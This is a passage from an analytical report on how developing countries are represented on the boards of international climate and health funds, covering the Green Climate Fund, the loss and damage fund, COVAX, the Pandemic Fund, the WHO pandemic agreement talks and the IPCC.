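When governments created the Green Climate Fund in 2010, they returned to equal numbers, with 12 board members from developed countries and 12 from developing countries. Three of the developing countries' seats go to Africa, three to Asia and the Pacific, and three to Latin America and the Caribbean. Small island states have one seat, the least developed countries have one, and the last goes to developing countries outside these groups. Each side provides a co-chair. The Pandemic Fund's board later adopted a similar balance between donor and recipient governments.

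At first the board could act only by consensus, which let any single member stop a project. In July 2018 members spent most of a meeting arguing and approved no projects, and the executive director resigned. An insider who spoke to Devex, an international development news service, traced the breakdown to 2015, when the board approved its first projects before settling its policies on matters such as eligibility and co-financing. Without agreed policies, some members had refused projects because of their own countries' rules, even when the projects met the fund's criteria.

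Developing countries disagreed about whether to allow votes. *Developing world split on climate finance at UN flagship fund* (2019) describes the argument between Ronald Jumeau of Seychelles and Ayman Shasly of Saudi Arabia. Jumeau wanted the quickest procedure available, because delays hurt the most vulnerable countries. Shasly thought that voting would put developing countries in "an inferior position", with governments pressuring their board members over how to vote. Both men spoke for the Global South, and no compromise would have fully represented them both.

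The board adopted a fallback vote on 9 July 2019. *Green Fund Board agrees on procedure for decision-making* (Bose, 2019) cites sources who said developed countries had made it a condition for contributing new money. The vote requires a four-fifths majority, or 20 votes if all 24 members take part, so blocking a decision then takes five members rather than one. *UN fund removes veto power over climate projects* (Climate Home News) notes that the United States had recently intervened against a Chinese bid, so the change also removed a power that a donor had used.

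Donors and the island states both got the procedure they wanted. Saudi Arabia lost a veto that it could have used against any project it disliked, including one in Seychelles.

### From a board vote to a bank transfer

The Green Climate Fund finances projects such as sea walls and solar plants through accredited entities. These are development banks, UN agencies, national ministries and other organisations that have passed checks on how they handle money and protect people affected by their projects. By July 2026 the fund had accredited 58 international entities and 119 national or regional ones, according to its fifteenth report to the climate conference. National and regional bodies make up two-thirds of the partners, but the fund's work with them has grown only at "a modest pace", according to the same report. Accreditation also does not give a small ministry the staff to design a large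 project.

The money comes from voluntary pledges. The Green Climate Fund's *Status of Pledges and Contributions* (2026) lists $9.32 billion in pledges announced in the first fundraising round. Nine of the donors were developing countries, including Mexico, Mongolia and Viet Nam. Later rounds were larger, and in November 2026 Solomon Islands became the first country to pledge to the next one (Green Climate Fund, 2026). Because some developing countries also contribute, donors and recipients are less clearly divided in practice than they are on the board.

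By 31 July 2026 the board had approved $20.4 billion for 359 projects in 135 countries, and the fund had paid out $6.89 billion, about a third. The gap is partly explained by the fact that projects may run for many years and receive their money in stages. By then, 76 projects had received all of theirs. But more than $2 billion was for projects that were not under way, most of which were still waiting for a funding agreement to take effect.

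Until recently, partners waited more than two years for comments on a concept note, the short outline they submit before a full proposal goes to the board. The fund says comments now take less than two months on average, and it aims to bring a new project from concept to the board within nine months. Of 39 proposals that arrived between January 2025 and July 2026, 16 had met the target, 22 were on schedule and one was late because of a technical review. These are the fund's own figures, and the 22 could still miss the target.

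After approval, the partner and the fund must sign an agreement and meet its conditions before the first payment. Climate Funds Update (2026), a project that tracks climate money, reports that the fund made progress on its legal backlog in 2025. Some partners were still struggling after that. At a board meeting described in GCF Watch's *Day 3 of the 44th GCF Board Meeting*, a $34 million project needed a second extension to conclude its agreement, and the board granted it without comment. But on 29 October 2026, the same day it announced the round of approvals, the fund signed agreements for ten newly approved projects, according to the Green Climate Fund's *GCF advances 10 newly approved climate projects towards implementation* (2026).

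### A developing-country majority on the loss and damage board

Vulnerable countries spent decades asking richer ones to pay for unavoidable harm from climate change. Governments agreed to set up the Fund for responding to Loss and Damage in 2022 and settled its terms in 2023, without accepting legal liability. Developing countries hold 14 of its 26 board seats, including two for small island states and two for the least developed countries.

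The developing countries' majority gives them only slightly more voting power than equal seats would. If consensus fails, a decision needs four-fifths of the votes, or 21 if everyone takes part. Even if all 14 developing-country members voted together, they would need the votes of seven of the 12 developed-country members. On the Green Climate Fund's board, which has 12 members from each group, they would need eight. The two extra seats also let more countries speak and help write the decisions.

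The fund has so far asked for proposals only under a start-up programme worth $250 million. According to a UNFCCC presentation, the programme offers grants of $5 million to $20 million, with at least half the money for small island states and the least developed countries. Between December 2025 and July 2026, governments sent in 176 applications for a total of $2.8 billion, according to Carbon Brief's *Nepal's $20m 'loss-and-damage' claim only covers 0.7% of flood costs* (2026). The average request was about $16 million, so the programme could pay for roughly 16 requests of that size.

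Donors had pledged $822 million to the loss and damage fund by September 2026, and the fund had paid out nothing. According to Palmuu's *Loss & Damage Fund* (2026), the World Bank, the fund's interim trustee, reported in July that $474 million was available. Some donors have been slow to pay. An earlier count in e-mc2.gr's *Wealthy nations accused of delaying loss and damage fund with slow payments* found that Italy, Luxembourg and the European Union had given no date for paying. The United Arab Emirates, which negotiates with the G77, was paying in instalments, as were Australia and Sweden.

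On 26 August 2026, an avalanche of rock and ice in the Himalayas sent floods through Nepal that killed more than 1,400 people and left thousands missing. Nepal asked the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage (FRLD) for $20 million, the most a country can request in one application. Board members representing the least developed countries, Africa and Asia-Pacific demanded an emergency meeting. At that meeting, on 22 October, the board set the money aside and agreed to let Nepal apply outside the normal period. Fill The Fund's *FRLD Responds to Nepal Floods* (2026) credits this outcome to the members' demand and seven weeks of public pressure. Fill The Fund is a campaign with an interest in claiming that pressure worked, but the board's French co-chair had said a year earlier, after a hurricane in Jamaica, that humanitarian response was not the fund's job, which lends its account some support.

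This is fairly good evidence that the seats made a difference, because the members who called for the meeting were acting for a country in trouble and used a power that an adviser would not have had. The scale of the disaster must have helped too. But the $20 million was less than half a per cent of what Nepal expected to spend on rebuilding, and Nepal still had to submit a proposal and get it approved.

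Developed countries accepted the payment but tried to limit its implications for the future. *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide $20 million aid for Nepal* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, says the European Union's Jan Dusik called it a source of learning but not a precedent. Ali Tauqeer Sheikh of Pakistan replied, "Please do not define the boundaries for learning." Rich governments had taken much the same position on the ozone fund 36 years earlier.

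The argument moved to the COP31 climate conference in Antalya in November. China wanted a deadline for creating a rapid payment system, so that the next disaster would not require another extraordinary board meeting. Developed countries, including the EU and Britain, wanted to give the board no new guidance. *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026) reports that the officials chairing the talks removed explicit references to rapid payments because governments disagreed so widely. The final text encourages the board to learn from its response to Nepal. Nepal left the conference without further help, according to *Nepal hoped for flood aid at COP31. It got nothing* (Bittle, 2026).

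### What held the money up

Board disputes don't seem to account for most of the lost time at the Green Climate Fund, though we would expect them to if broad membership makes boards slow. The board approved nothing in July 2018 but approved more than $1 billion at its next meeting in October, so the open dispute delayed funding by about three months. Partners once waited more than two years for comments on a short outline, even though the fund's staff could write those comments without a vote. After managers made this a priority, the wait fell to under two months, while the board still had 12 members each from developed and developing countries.

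Some of the paperwork problems stemmed from board politics. The board was responsible for the policies that Devex's insider said were missing, and project staff had to work around the gaps for years. The board also wrote the accreditation rules that applicants found burdensome, and it did not overhaul them until 2025, as Devex reported in *GCF board approves record $1.2B in funding and accreditation overhaul*. Board disputes therefore probably caused more than three months of delay, though it is hard to say how much more. It is also unclear whether developing countries caused most of that delay, since donors also used their vetoes and disagreed about policy.

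The loss and damage fund's longest recent delay came from a rush of applications. The board had planned to consider the first grants in July 2026. Nearly 100 applications arrived on the final day, according to the consultancy E Co., and staff could not assess them in time, so the board postponed the decision until December. Even if the board approves grants then, countries that applied when the programme opened will have waited a year for an answer and will not yet have been paid.

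The board's arguments have also caused delays. In April 2025 its members met in Barbados to agree on the start-up programme and were still deadlocked the day before they were due to leave. Elizabeth Thompson, a board member from Barbados, told Devex that she threatened to lock members "in this room" until they decided, and they had a deal the next day. A longer dispute, over the World Bank's role in the fund, stalled a system for supporting applicant countries, according to *Loss and Damage Fund Board Meeting Reveals Friction over World Bank Role* (Hong, 2026).

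In 2023, developing countries opposed putting the fund at the World Bank, while supporters of the plan said that using an existing institution would be quicker. ActionAid USA's *Starved for Resources* (2026) now attributes much of the delay to the bank's arrangements. ActionAid USA always disliked the choice, so its judgement should carry somewhat less weight. Still, the donors' preferred option had not produced a payment in almost three years, and a board controlled solely by donors would presumably have chosen the same host.

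The fund had $474 million available in July, nearly twice the size of the start-up programme and enough to pay every grant the programme allowed. Late donor money therefore explains less about the first payment than campaigners sometimes suggest. The shortage matters more for later programmes, which a board unsure of its income is likely to keep small. Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, reported a letter in which 200 organisations warned that the fund could run out of money by 2027 unless developed countries contributed immediately. Developing countries have a majority on the board, but they can't use it to make donors such as Italy pay.

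### When the largest economy leaves

The United States has left two of the four boards. It gave up its place on the loss and damage board in March 2025. Earlier that year it had cancelled $4 billion in outstanding pledges to the Green Climate Fund, and in January 2026 it announced that it was leaving that fund and giving up its board seat. It also began withdrawing from the UN climate convention and the UN's climate science panel. However, it is a member of the ozone committee for 2026.

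American companies sell many of the replacement chemicals, which may explain part of the difference. The Senate approved the ozone treaty's latest amendment by 69 votes to 27 in 2022, a margin no climate treaty would get. The United States has stayed in the ozone fund even though it shares power equally with Cuba and India, so equal seats are unlikely to be the main reason it left the Green Climate Fund.

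The Green Climate Fund has kept approving money at a high rate despite losing the American pledge. Its board approved a record $3.26 billion in 2025 (Mersie, *Green Climate Fund hits record $3.26B in project finance for 2025*, 2025) and more than $3 billion again in 2026 (Green Climate Fund, *GCF financing tops USD 3 billion for consecutive record year*, 2026). A new way of calculating how much the fund can safely commit helped by raising its limit for the current period by more than $4 billion. The higher limit lets the board use its resources sooner, but it can't replace a large donor indefinitely.

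### Whether a seat brings money home

The best-known evidence that board members' countries get more money comes from the World Bank. Most borrowing countries share a director with others and hold the post only some of the time. *Corporate Governance at the World Bank and the Dilemma of Global Governance* (Ashwin Kaja and Eric Werker, 2010) therefore compares how much a country borrowed while it had someone on the board with how much it borrowed otherwise. In the bank's main lending arm, a developing country's funding roughly doubled while it served, a gain of about $60 million.

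Kaja and Werker thought that boardroom culture explained this better than formal voting power. Directors who meet every week may be reluctant to challenge a colleague's project, and they also learn what staff want to see in a proposal. If Kaja and Werker are right, changing the voting rule would do little to reduce the advantage. The comparison has a weakness, since a government may push harder for the post when it has large projects coming up. The doubled funding is also lending, which countries have to repay.

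They found no significant effect in the arm that serves the poorest countries. In *Membership No Longer Has Its Privileges* (2013), Kevin Morrison studied the same arm over a longer period and found that board members once had an advantage, which later faded. That arm allocates much of its money by a formula based on a country's income and the quality of its policies. This seems likely to be part of the explanation, since a formula leaves less room for favours.

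Evidence from climate bodies is thinner. The nearest case is the board of the Clean Development Mechanism, a UN scheme that let projects in developing countries earn carbon credits and sell them. *What Determines UN Approval of Greenhouse Gas Emission Reduction Projects in Developing Countries?* (Florens Flues, Axel Michaelowa and Katharina Michaelowa, 2010) found that political factors, including whether the countries concerned had a member on the board, helped to predict approval even after controlling for a project's formal quality. The board decided whether projects could earn credits and did not allocate money, so the size of any effect may be different for a fund.

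It would be hard to isolate the effect of holding a seat in a similar study of the ozone committee. China has often sat on the committee and has received more from the Multilateral Fund than any other country. But it also made and used more ozone-depleting chemicals than any other developing country, so it would have received a lot of money even without a seat.

If a seat on a climate board doubles a country's grants, it has the real influence that reformers want for Southern seats. But Hanna Pitkin's substantive representation means acting for the people one represents, and in a constituency seat these include people in other countries. If Honduras speaks for several Latin American states and all of them get more projects, it has represented them. If only Honduras gets more, its member has used a shared seat for its own country's gain, and with a fixed budget the neighbours may have lost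 funding as a result. Kaja and Werker's result looks more like national gain, because countries gained in the years when they held the post themselves.

Donors can also use their seats for their own benefit, for instance by favouring projects that suit their companies or allies. Removing recipients from the board would not prevent this. It makes more sense to limit what any member can do for their own country, either by having members sit out votes on projects there or by fixing shares of the money in advance. The Green Climate Fund aims to spend half its adaptation money on small island states, the least developed countries and African states. These countries have received 62 per cent, even though most of them have no board member at any given time. However, fixed shares deal poorly with surprises, and a formula would not have led to an emergency meeting for Nepal.

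The loss and damage fund's first grants should offer an early test of whether a board seat helps a country win funding. Fourteen developing countries have full seats on the board, and the start-up programme can pay for about 16 of the 176 requests if they are of average size. If members' countries won half of the grants, other applicants would have good reason to ask why, although with so few grants a single large disaster could also change the result.

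## Pandemic bodies: from advice on vaccine sharing to votes on preparedness money

Developing countries had been voting on ozone grants for almost thirty years when Covid-19 arrived. The bodies that agencies and donors set up in 2020 to share out vaccines mostly gave them advisory seats rather than votes. In 2022, the new Pandemic Fund gave recipient governments as many votes as donor governments. Developing countries have even more power in the talks on the WHO's Pandemic Agreement, because negotiators seek consensus and African countries bargain as a bloc.

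### Who designed COVAX

The WHO, the European Commission, France and the Gates Foundation launched the Access to COVID-19 Tools Accelerator in April 2020. It was a partnership of existing health agencies with no legal identity of its own, and it covered tests, treatments, vaccines and health systems. Its vaccine arm, COVAX, was mainly the idea of Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research. The WHO helped run COVAX, and UNICEF did much of the buying and shipping.

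COVAX's designers wanted it to be a buyers' club for the whole world. Governments would pool their orders to spread the risk of backing a vaccine that failed and to give small countries some of the bargaining power of large ones. Richer members would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for those of 92 lower-income economies. Each country would first receive doses in proportion to its population, until it had enough for a fifth of its people.

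Poorer countries could voice their views in two main forums. The Accelerator's Facilitation Council, which Norway and South Africa co-chaired, first met in September 2020, more than four months after the launch. It could offer political advice and help raise money, but it had no budget and could not instruct the agencies. The recipients' own forum, the AMC Engagement Group, brought the 92 economies together with donors to hear about COVAX's progress and comment on it. Gavi's board made the final decisions on the vaccine money. Developing-country governments held five of its 28 seats, as many as donor governments, and the rest went to UN agencies, the Gates Foundation, industry, independent members and others.

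A health minister from Malawi could therefore object to the terms of a vaccine contract but not vote on whether to sign it, which counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder. Two outside evaluations, by the consultancies Dalberg in 2021 and Open Consultants in 2022, concluded that poorer countries and civil society groups had too little say, a problem that went back to the design stage. The designers had a reasonable excuse, since they were working in the first weeks of a pandemic and negotiating a formal structure with 190 governments would have taken months, but that doesn't explain why the places remained advisory for the next two years.

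### Why the doses came late

COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021. The first shipment, 600,000 doses, reached Ghana on 24 February 2021. COVAX had hoped to send out about 100 million doses by the end of March, but had delivered only 38 million by early April. It delivered its billionth dose, half its target, on 15 January 2022. By the time it closed at the end of 2023, it had supplied nearly two billion doses to 146 economies and, by Gavi's estimate, prevented at least 2.7 million deaths in the poorer ones.

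Much of the delay came from COVAX's lack of early funding. By the end of 2020, donors had given it about $2.4 billion for the poorer economies. A single US contract with AstraZeneca, announced in May 2020, was worth up to $1.2 billion. Rich governments could order early from several companies at once and pay for vaccines that might not work. By the time COVAX had the cash to sign large contracts, many other orders were ahead of its own.

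Export limits caused much of the remaining damage. COVAX relied on the Serum Institute of India for most of its early supply. The Indian government held back exports in March 2021 as infections surged at home, and shipments to COVAX did not resume until November. India was one of the 92 economies entitled to donor-funded doses. More seats for Southern countries might not have prevented the export limits, because India would have been a strong candidate for one.

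The African Union's own vaccine-buying effort is a fairly good test of how much representation could have done. African governments and institutions ran it, with no donor majority to overrule them, but full control of the purchasing body did not get Africa priority for vaccines. They ordered 220 million doses from Johnson & Johnson in March 2021, and monthly deliveries began only in August. Meanwhile, a South African factory was bottling the same vaccine, and the company shipped millions of doses from there to Europe.

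Representation probably mattered more for who got which doses, and in what condition. Under COVAX's rules, self-financing countries could request doses for up to half their people, while donor-funded economies had to plan on doses for a fifth. In June 2021 Britain, which had plenty of vaccine, received more than half a million doses through COVAX. Donors also gave away doses close to expiring, and in December 2021 alone poorer countries turned down more than 100 million, mostly for that reason. Clinics need time to plan a vaccination drive. A voting member from a recipient country would have known this and could have written it into the rules for donations. African and COVAX officials asked donors for a minimum shelf life of ten weeks, but only in November 2021, after months of short-dated deliveries.

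A better-designed COVAX board might have wasted fewer doses and shared the early ones more sensibly. But it could not have made up a shortfall of about a billion doses, because governments did not need COVAX's permission to buy doses or block their export.

### A donor-heavy design that lasted ten weeks

The World Bank's directors approved a fund for pandemic preparedness on 30 June 2022. Its grants pay for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers, mostly before an outbreak and sometimes during one. The bank would host the fund and hold its money. Early plans for the fund's board favoured donors.

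*A Scoping Review of Governance Challenges in International Health* (2022) quotes the economists Jayati Ghosh and Mariana Mazzucato, who called the plan for the pandemic fund a "deeply retrograde, insular design". In August, Clark and Pradhan (2022) asked whether rich governments and foundations would run the fund or lower-income countries and civil society would have full votes. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, had co-chaired an independent review of the Covid-19 response. Global Health Hub Germany's *What will the Financial Intermediary Fund for Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness and Response* describes equal decision-making as a key point in the discussions.

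The critics won most of what they asked for. On 8 September the board adopted the Pandemic Fund's *Financial Intermediary Fund for Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness and Response Governance Framework* (2022), which set out 21 votes. Nine go to donor governments, nine to "co-investors" (the fund's name for governments that can receive grants), two to civil society and one to foundations. The earlier plan was weighted towards donors, and Transparency International Global Health's *Why the World Bank’s Pandemic Fund Must Get Governance and Accountability Right* links the change to complaints that donors dominated the board. The change took ten weeks, so it can hardly have delayed the fund much.

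Civil society did less well. Groups had just four days to nominate people for their two seats and a long list of criteria to meet, according to *A Scoping Review*. Transparency International Global Health also objected that civil society had no observers on the board.

Donor and recipient governments have equal numbers of seats, but a big donor can have one to itself, as the United States, the European Commission and Germany did in the membership list published by the Pandemic Fund (2024). Recipient governments always share theirs with others in their region. China, Indonesia, India and South Africa were among the first contributors, so the donors' group is not purely Northern. The two co-chairs on the membership list came from Indonesia and Rwanda.

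### Counting to seven and eight

The board decides by consensus if it can, and members can record an objection without blocking a decision. If consensus fails, any voting member can call for a vote. A proposal then needs support from two-thirds of the members present in each of two groups. The nine donor governments and the foundations make up one group, with ten votes. The nine recipient governments and the two civil society members make up the other, with eleven.

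With everyone present, a grant needs seven votes from the donor group and eight from the recipient group, so any four members of either group can block it. For example, Rwanda's constituency and three others in its group could block a condition that all ten donors wanted. A minority on each side has more blocking power here than under the ozone fund's double majority, where one side usually needs four of its seven members to stop a decision alone.

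The two civil society members cannot block a proposal by themselves, because the nine recipient governments have more than the eight votes their group needs. But if six of those governments were in favour and three against, the proposal would need both civil society votes to reach eight. Only one of the two members has to come from an organisation based in a recipient country, so an organisation based in London could cast the deciding vote on the recipients' side.

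Committees, staff and technical experts do much of the work before the board meets. The three committees, on governance, strategy and finance, include members from both groups but can only advise unless the board delegates a decision to them (Pandemic Fund, 2025). The World Bank houses the staff who write the calls for proposals and recruit the technical experts. A senior WHO official chairs the expert panel, and its vice-chair must come from a regional health organisation or a potential recipient country.

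### Where the grant money went

Countries apply together with an approved partner such as the World Bank or UNICEF. Staff first check each application's eligibility. In the first round 135 of 179 passed, according to Aidspan's *The Pandemic Fund allocates $338 million in resilience grants to 37 countries*. The experts then score each proposal on its technical merits and make recommendations, but the board chooses the winners and can depart from their advice. The dates for the first two rounds come from the Pandemic Fund's inaugural progress report, and those for the third from its later notices.

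| Round | Call announced | Applications closed | Board chose projects | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 March 2023 | 19 May 2023 | 19 July 2023 | $338 million, 19 projects |
| Second | 22 December 2023 | 17 May 2024 | 18 October 2024 | $547 million, 28 projects |
| Third | 19 December 2024 | 6 June and 22 August 2025 | 19 November 2025 | $500 million, 20 projects |

Applicants asked the Pandemic Fund for $2.56 billion in the first round and $4.59 billion in the second, and each time it funded about an eighth of the amount requested. Early expressions of interest had totaled more than $7 billion, according to the World Bank's *Pandemic Fund closes its first Call for Proposals* (2023). The board deliberately kept the first round small, as a learning exercise, but the shortage has continued. The Pandemic Fund's *2nd Progress Report Executive Summary* (2026) reports that requests over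 all three rounds totaled more than six times the money available.

The time from announcement to decision also grew, from four and a half months in the first round to ten in the second and eleven in the third. Part of the extra time went to applicants, who had 11 weeks in the first round and 21 in the second, which may well have helped small health ministries. After the third decision, the board took another 12 weeks to formally allocate the money, in February 2026 (Pandemic Fund, 2026). Recipient governments had the same number of votes in every round, so their presence doesn't explain why later rounds took longer.

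In emergencies the board has moved much faster. The WHO declared mpox an international emergency on 14 August 2024, and five weeks later the board approved about $128 million for ten affected countries. In 2026, after the WHO's May declaration on the Ebola outbreak in central and eastern Africa, the board held a special meeting and made up to $220.6 million available for the response. allAfrica's *Pandemic Fund Announces Emergency Funding for Ebola Response* (2026) carried the announcement on 2 June. These are approval dates, not payment dates, and the mpox grants came from applications already under review. Even so, the board agreed within weeks both times, although any four recipients can block a decision.

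It is harder to show that the recipients' votes changed where the money went. Sub-Saharan Africa received over half of the funding in the second round and 43 per cent across the first two, so its share of the first was under a third. Think Global Health had reported sustained criticism of the fund that July. Africa CDC (2025), the African Union's public health agency, put Africa's share of the third round at $234 million, or 47 per cent. But recipients had nine votes in the first round too, so the votes alone can't explain the increase after that round. The criticism may have helped, and African countries may have written better applications the second time.

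Competition between applications puts the weakest states at a disadvantage. Mexico and Türkiye each won about $25 million in the third round, while Afghanistan, the Central African Republic and Haiti were still on the fund's list of high-risk countries it had never supported. When the board met in Kigali to choose the third-round projects, it agreed to hold a separate round for countries on that list, with amounts set aside in advance and a year to apply. The Pandemic Fund's *Announcement* (2025) doesn't record who proposed the separate round. If the recipient members did, they gave up money their own countries might have won, which would be substantive representation in Pitkin's sense.

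### What a virus sample is worth

The WHO Pandemic Agreement deals with a problem that COVAX ran into, the lack of any right to vaccine doses. If a laboratory in the Democratic Republic of Congo finds a new virus and puts its genetic sequence in an online database, a company in Boston or Hyderabad can use the sequence to design a vaccine, sometimes within days and without receiving a physical sample. During Covid-19, Southern countries shared samples quickly and then waited longest for vaccines.

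Governments agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic agreement and adopted it on 20 May 2025. They left the hardest part, the system for pathogen access and benefit-sharing, to an annex, and no country can ratify the agreement until the annex is finished. *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’* (Cullinan, 2026) lists the clauses that depend on the annex. In a pandemic or an international health emergency, manufacturers would donate at least 10 per cent of their vaccines, tests and treatments to the WHO and reserve another 10 per cent for it at cost.

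Southern countries have plenty of seats in these talks. A Brazilian and a British official co-chaired the working group, with vice-chairs from Eswatini, Qatar, Thailand and Australia, according to the WHO's *Report of the meeting* (2025). The African group speaks for 50 states: the 47 members of the WHO's African region plus Egypt, Somalia and Sudan. It often works with the Group for Equity, 33 countries that include Bangladesh, Brazil, China, India and South Africa. India and China have large vaccine industries, so the rules would also bind their own companies.

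In December 2025, more than 80 states, most of them from these two groups, submitted draft contracts under which manufacturers would pay a subscription, share technology and license pandemic products to other makers. Under the African group's "federated model", countries or regions would keep the pathogen materials and raw data, and companies would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before getting access. The European Union's "hybrid model" would connect existing laboratories and open databases under shared rules, with different routes for different users.

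*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) lists several features that the two plans share: a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, a permanent identifier that links each sample to its sequences, and some form of binding contract. The dispute is mostly about when the obligations start and whom they cover. European negotiators say that requiring a full contract at the first stage of research would burden small companies and university laboratories, many of which will never sell a vaccine, and push users to get their data elsewhere. Developing countries fear that if the contract comes later, companies will already have the samples and data they need.

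### What the bloc has won so far

The agreement requires access and benefits to be "on an equal footing". Its two 10 per cent clauses would have been valuable in 2021 if companies had complied with them. When governments extended the talks in May 2026, they told the working group to produce "legally binding contracts to be negotiated and signed with WHO". Buder reads this as leaving less room for benefits that depend on goodwill. The European Union's plan now includes contracts too, though the EU still opposes the standard contracts that developing countries want.

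Nobody has yet received a dose under the Pandemic Agreement. The annex was due at the World Health Assembly in May 2026, but governments missed that date and extended the deadline to May 2027. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that the September meeting ended without consensus and that several delegations saw no reason to rush. After two more weeks of talks in November, the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). The target is still May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. If governments keep to their schedule, the annex will have taken almost two years and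 the whole negotiation about five and a half.

### Did bargaining delay protection?

Americo Zampetti, the EU's chief negotiator, told members of the European Parliament in September that an "ideologically driven" annex was holding the whole agreement hostage, and he called the demand for contracts transactional. An Ebola outbreak was spreading in the Democratic Republic of Congo at the time. Some of the pressure to finish has also come from the Global South. In June, allAfrica's *Open Letter to Leaders of G7, G20, Brics and All Nations* (2026), written jointly from Geneva and Brasília, urged leaders to complete the deal.

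Developing countries answer that the contracts would make the system work. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Indonesia responded to the charge of being transactional by saying there is nothing unusual in wanting to know what each side has promised. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Algeria said at the November session that providers would not trust a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience". Pakistan said that "countries will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back."

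There is a precedent for countries refusing to share. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO's laboratories after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Governments took until 2011 to agree on a framework for influenza, under which vaccine makers sign contracts with the WHO promising a share of their doses in a flu pandemic. The episode shows that such contracts are possible, and that without them one well-placed country can hold up sharing.

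Countries don't always refuse to share pathogen data without a contract. South Africa and Botswana published the sequence of the Omicron variant in November 2021 with no contract in place, and other countries responded with travel bans. *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026) argues that control over samples gives countries less leverage than it appears to, because a virus spreads and companies can get it from another country. It adds that tying benefits to information slows the scientific cooperation that vaccines depend on. It proposes enforcing dose sharing when companies seek approval to sell a product, since governments have strong leverage over companies at that point and nobody has to prove whose sample was used.

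Love is probably right about the later stages of a pandemic. But in the first days, when fast sharing matters most, one country may have the only samples. His alternative also depends on the governments that control large drug markets. The United States, which has the largest market, left the WHO in January 2026 and seems unlikely to make its companies give doses to the organisation. A contract with the WHO could still bind an American company that wanted early access to a virus, so the developing countries' plan now has an advantage it lacked when the talks began.

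The delay has probably done less harm so far than Zampetti's complaint implies. Even if governments had finished the annex on time in May 2026, sixty ratifications would have taken many months, and the dose-sharing clauses would not have been in force for this year's Ebola outbreak. The harm grows with each further year, and it would be enormous if a pandemic began before the clauses took effect. Either side could end most of the dispute, the European Union by accepting standard contracts or the African group by dropping its demand for them, so blaming the lost year on Southern bargaining alone assumes that the European position was right.

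The claim that nobody would have joined a weaker deal is also difficult to test. Most developing countries might well have signed an agreement with voluntary benefits, since they would have lost little by signing. It is much more doubtful that their laboratories would then have sent samples within days, and the agreement's value to rich countries depends largely on that speed. Some advocates no longer want to wait for everyone. Think Global Health's *Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo* (2026) urges African countries and like-minded partners to work together to get what they need from the agreement. A smaller group could move faster, but it would need to include enough vaccine makers to have doses to share.

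## The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change: regional quotas and the dispute over its timetable

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is an advisory body that assesses climate research for 195 member states. While the pandemic talks stalled over vaccine doses and contracts, the IPCC's members have failed for almost three years to agree on when its next reports should come out. Several developing countries say a quick schedule would shut out their scientists and officials. Others, many of them small islands, say they need the science soon.

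### From an election to an approved summary

The UN's weather and environment agencies set up the panel in 1988. It does no research of its own, but volunteer scientists review published research and summarize the state of knowledge in cycles of roughly five to seven years. (The UN's newer scientific panel on AI reports every year.) The climate panel's assessments can be very influential. Keating (2026), in a *Q&A* for Carbon Brief, notes that the 2013–14 assessment is credited with informing the Paris Agreement's temperature goal.

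Governments begin each cycle by electing a bureau of 34 scientists to lead the work. The bureau consists of the chair, three vice-chairs, two people who run a task force on counting national emissions, and the co-chairs and vice-chairs of three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II the impacts of climate change and how people can adapt, and Working Group III ways to cut emissions. Excluding the chair, Africa has seven seats on the bureau, Asia six and Europe eight. South America, the south-west Pacific, and a region that combines North America, Central America and the Caribbean have four each.

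Because the quotas are regional, they don't guarantee a seat to any poor country. The United States and Haiti compete for the same four places, and Australia and Vanuatu compete with each other in another region. Each working group has one co-chair from the North and one from the South. The Southern co-chairs came from China, India and South Africa in the sixth cycle, and come from China, Singapore and Malaysia in the current, seventh cycle. Nobody from Latin America or a least developed country has been a co-chair in either cycle.

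Governments then agree on an outline for each report and nominate authors. *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025) reports that an official called the focal point, often in the environment ministry or the weather service, decides which names to send. Observer organisations can also nominate people. For the seventh cycle, the IPCC received 3,771 names, and its bureau appointed 664 of them. The UK government's *IPCC Seventh Assessment Report (AR7)* (2025) lists geographical representation among the selection criteria, alongside expertise, gender balance and a mix of newcomers and experienced authors.

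The drafts go through three rounds of review, first by experts, then by experts and governments together, and finally by governments alone. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) describes the last step, in which delegates approve each report's Summary for Policymakers line by line and by consensus, so a single government can delay agreement on a sentence. Malawi has as much formal power over the text as Germany, but Germany can send more people. In a ministry with one climate official, that person has to read the drafts alongside all their other work.

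### Counting the authors

The first assessment, in 1990, had about 100 authors, fewer than 20 per cent of them from Southern institutions, according to Carbon Brief's *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*. Tandon puts the share for the seventh at 42 per cent, a record for a full assessment. The IPCC reports that 51 per cent come from developing countries and economies in transition, up from 44 per cent in the sixth. That figure isn't strictly a count of the Global South, because "economies in transition" usually means Russia and other formerly communist states.

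Half the authors are citizens of Southern countries, but some of them work in the North, which explains much of the gap. Of the 59 authors at British institutions, 28 are citizens of other countries, including Kenya and Chile. Scientists have told Carbon Brief that people from the South often find it easier to apply through a Northern institution. Some authors also move the other way. Saudi institutions have 13 authors, including an employee of the oil company Aramco, but only five authors are Saudi citizens.

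It isn't obvious which measure is better. A Kenyan who works in Britain may bring knowledge of Kenya's rivers to a chapter, but the contacts and prestige go to a British university.

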